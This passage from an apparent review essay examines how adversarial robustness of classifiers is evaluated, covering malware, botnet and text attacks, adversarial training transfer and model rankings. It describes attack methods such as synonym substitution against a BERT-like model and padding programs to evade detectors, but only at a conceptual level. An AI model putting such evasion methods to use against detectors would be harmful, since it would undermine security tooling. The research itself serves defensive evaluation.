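An altered program can fool a detector only if its list of features does, so a search over every possible list would give a lower bound on robustness to real programs. A search limited to a small distance from the original program's features gives no such guarantee, because malware authors have no reason to keep their changes to those features small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an attacker can add useless material to a program's file to alter almost any feature that a detector reads from it.

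In network intrusion detection, fooling a classifier also doesn't guarantee a working cyberattack, even when the altered record is possible. Suppose an attacker floods a website with 10,000 packets a second to knock it offline. Reducing the rate to 10 packets a second may change the classifier's answer from "attack" to "harmless", and the record still obeys every rule of network traffic. But "harmless" is now the correct answer, because 10 packets a second won't knock the website offline.

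Many altered records fail before that point. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), up to 80.3% of an attack's outputs were invalid. Enforcing the domain's rules lowered the paper's measure of the classifiers' vulnerability by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. As with any correction applied after an attack, part of that drop may occur because the original search never looked for other attacks that would have worked.

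Some evaluators now report the two kinds of test separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with two tracks. In the first, the attack directly changes up to 100 of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features. In the second, the attack alters the malware itself, and developers may choose which features their detectors use. In both, a detector may raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps, which rules out a detector that labels every app as malware.

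### Does training on unrealistic attacks protect against realistic ones?

Unrealistic attacks take less compute than realistic ones. If they expose the same weaknesses, training a classifier to resist them should also help it resist realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in three domains. They use "unrealistic" broadly, to include inputs that can't occur at all.

**Text.** The cheap attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The attacks that the researchers considered realistic were TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute synonyms. They trained a small relative of BERT on ordinary text and then on attacked text. The table gives its robust accuracy:

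| Texts | Attack in the test | No training on attacks | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive and other tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive and other tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
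| News articles | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings gave 12% to 56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler. Even with four times as much training on misspellings, the improvement was still smaller.

TextFooler was probably not the more realistic attack. The researchers support their choice by reporting that a spelling checker undid 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. But a correctly spelled word can still be the wrong word. Chen and colleagues' raters accepted 96% of attacks with a few typing errors but only 44% of those with a few synonyms. The experiment is stronger evidence that protection against misspellings carries over poorly to word swaps than that training on unrealistic attacks fails.

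**Botnet traffic.** A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Here the cheap attack was projected gradient descent, and none of its outputs obeyed the known rules of network traffic. The realistic one was FENCE, which adjusts related features together so that its outputs obey the rules. Without training on attacks, the detectors' robust accuracy against FENCE was 0%, 85% and 71% on three datasets. Training on either attack raised it to 100% on all three. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower figures.)

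The two attacks exploited the same weakness. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses. Training the detector to resist impossible changes to that number also made it resist possible ones. Still, a score of 100% against one attack doesn't mean that another would fail. On similar botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues' longer searches reduced one ordinary network's robust accuracy from 94% to zero.

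**Windows malware.** The detector combined many decision trees, and the realistic attack was AIMED. The researchers retrained the detector with altered versions of 1,500 malicious files:

| Attack used for retraining | Outputs that obeyed the written rules | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.25% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0% | 76.83% |
| MOEVA without the rules | 2% | 75.35% |
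| MOEVA with the rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED helped. The other results were within one percentage point of the starting figure, a difference of about ten files out of roughly 1,070. Using 6,000 examples from the attacks that need less computation made no difference. Following the written rules didn't help either, because they cover only some of what makes a program work. Projected gradient descent was at a disadvantage because it can't attack decision trees directly, so the researchers ran it on a neural network and reused the results.

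To explain the differences, the researchers measured how far each attack moved an input, relative to the input's distance from the nearest correctly classified input of the class the attacker wanted. On average, AIMED moved a file 42 times that distance, while the attacks that needed less computation moved it about 0.02 times that distance. A few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MOEVA, but that is impossible for that many positive values averaging 0.02, so the figure probably belongs to AIMED. Even so, the researchers report that AIMED's largest changes were far greater than those of projected gradient descent. A raw score from projected gradient descent would therefore fail the first condition for a lower bound.

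Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones, by a similar amount and through the same features. Direction alone can't be enough, because the cosine between the two attacks' changes was about 0.9 for both text and botnets, yet the protection was partial in one and complete in the other. The cosine for malware was 0.39. Three domains are too few to show which of the other factors matters most. But a developer can use a small number of unrealistic examples to test whether the training helps, since in these experiments, when a small number didn't help, a larger number didn't either.

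### Should an evaluation start from a real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues reject the usual small-change test as a measure of security. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. They then ask what real attackers need to do:

| What the attacker must produce | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | They found no compelling example |
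| A version that keeps the original content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that gets past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems ordinary | An advertisement that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that delivers a message or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone by imitating the owner's face |

More than fifty papers had used small changes to randomly chosen inputs, but the papers concerned with security only occasionally mentioned a real-world danger. Perhaps the most common example was an altered stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can instead knock it over or put a bag over it, without knowing any machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes but recognises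 fewer ordinary signs.

Real attackers can also choose which input to start from. Suppose a spam filter has a robust accuracy of 60%, and a spammer has three different messages that would serve equally well. If the results are independent, the filter stops all three only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time. Even a valid lower bound on accuracy for each message would greatly understate the spammer's chance of getting at least one through.

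A year later, Carlini and colleagues agreed that tests with small changes are "highly limited" and don't match real threats perfectly, but defended them as useful. (Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.) Besides security, they argue, robustness tests can help find the worst that could happen by accident and compare machines with people. A change too small for people to notice is relevant to that comparison even if no attacker would use it. Gilmer and colleagues largely exempt such research from their criticism, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

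Researchers still disagree about how much a small-change test shows about security. Carlini and colleagues say that a classifier that fails the test is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks, though one that passes may not be robust either. Their claim about failure is persuasive for images that an attacker can upload as files, because the attacker could submit the same image that fooled the classifier, as long as it still shows its class. The claim is much weaker for tables and programs, where the input that caused the failure may be one that no attacker could produce. A failure there is a reason to look for a feasible attack, but it doesn't show that one exists.

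*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes the approach that Gilmer and colleagues recommend. The researchers began with Gmail and found that its malware detection depends partly on a single neural network that an attacker can fool by changing a few bytes of a file. Small changes can therefore matter in a real system, and the researchers knew that these did because they had studied how the network's mistakes would affect the rest of the system.

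### Do raw and corrected scores rank models the same way?

You can't rank models from lower bounds alone. If model A is right at least 20% of the time and model B at least 30%, A may still be the better model. The raw ranking is reliable only if the difference between raw and true accuracy is similar across models, or small compared with the gaps between their raw scores.

There is little direct published evidence on whether the uncorrected score is a worst case. Simonetto and colleagues conclude from TabularBench that ignoring the domain's rules overstates robustness, but this doesn't refute the idea that extra freedom for the attacker lowers the score, because neither of the benchmark's two scores is uncorrected. One comes from filtering out infeasible outputs and the other from searching within the rules. An uncorrected score would have counted the infeasible outputs that fooled the model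 as errors.

Those two corrections often rank models differently. Among five networks given ordinary training on loan data, STG had the lowest filtered score (66.4%) but the highest score under the rule-aware attack (53.6%). RLN had the second-highest filtered score (68.3%) but came last under the rule-aware attack, with zero. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.15 on loans and 0.62 on intensive-care data. Adversarial training raised these to 0.76 and 0.91, so an evaluator who compares only adversarially trained models is less likely to be misled.

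Changing the attack can reorder models even without any correction for validity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image classifiers under two sets of attacks. Switching to AutoAttack lowered their average robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04, and the rankings under the two sets had a correlation of 0.64. A study that compares raw and corrected rankings therefore has to use the same attack for both. Otherwise, a difference between the rankings could come from a stronger attack rather than from removing invalid inputs.

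For images, whether correction would change the ranking of two models probably depends on how close their scores are. Ordinary networks score near zero under AutoAttack and the best robust ones score above 70%, so no plausible correction would reverse their order. But removing invalid images raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network by 5.8 points, and its uncorrected lead over the previous record holder was only 3.0 points. If the attack produced many more invalid images for the older network, correcting both scores could put that network ahead.
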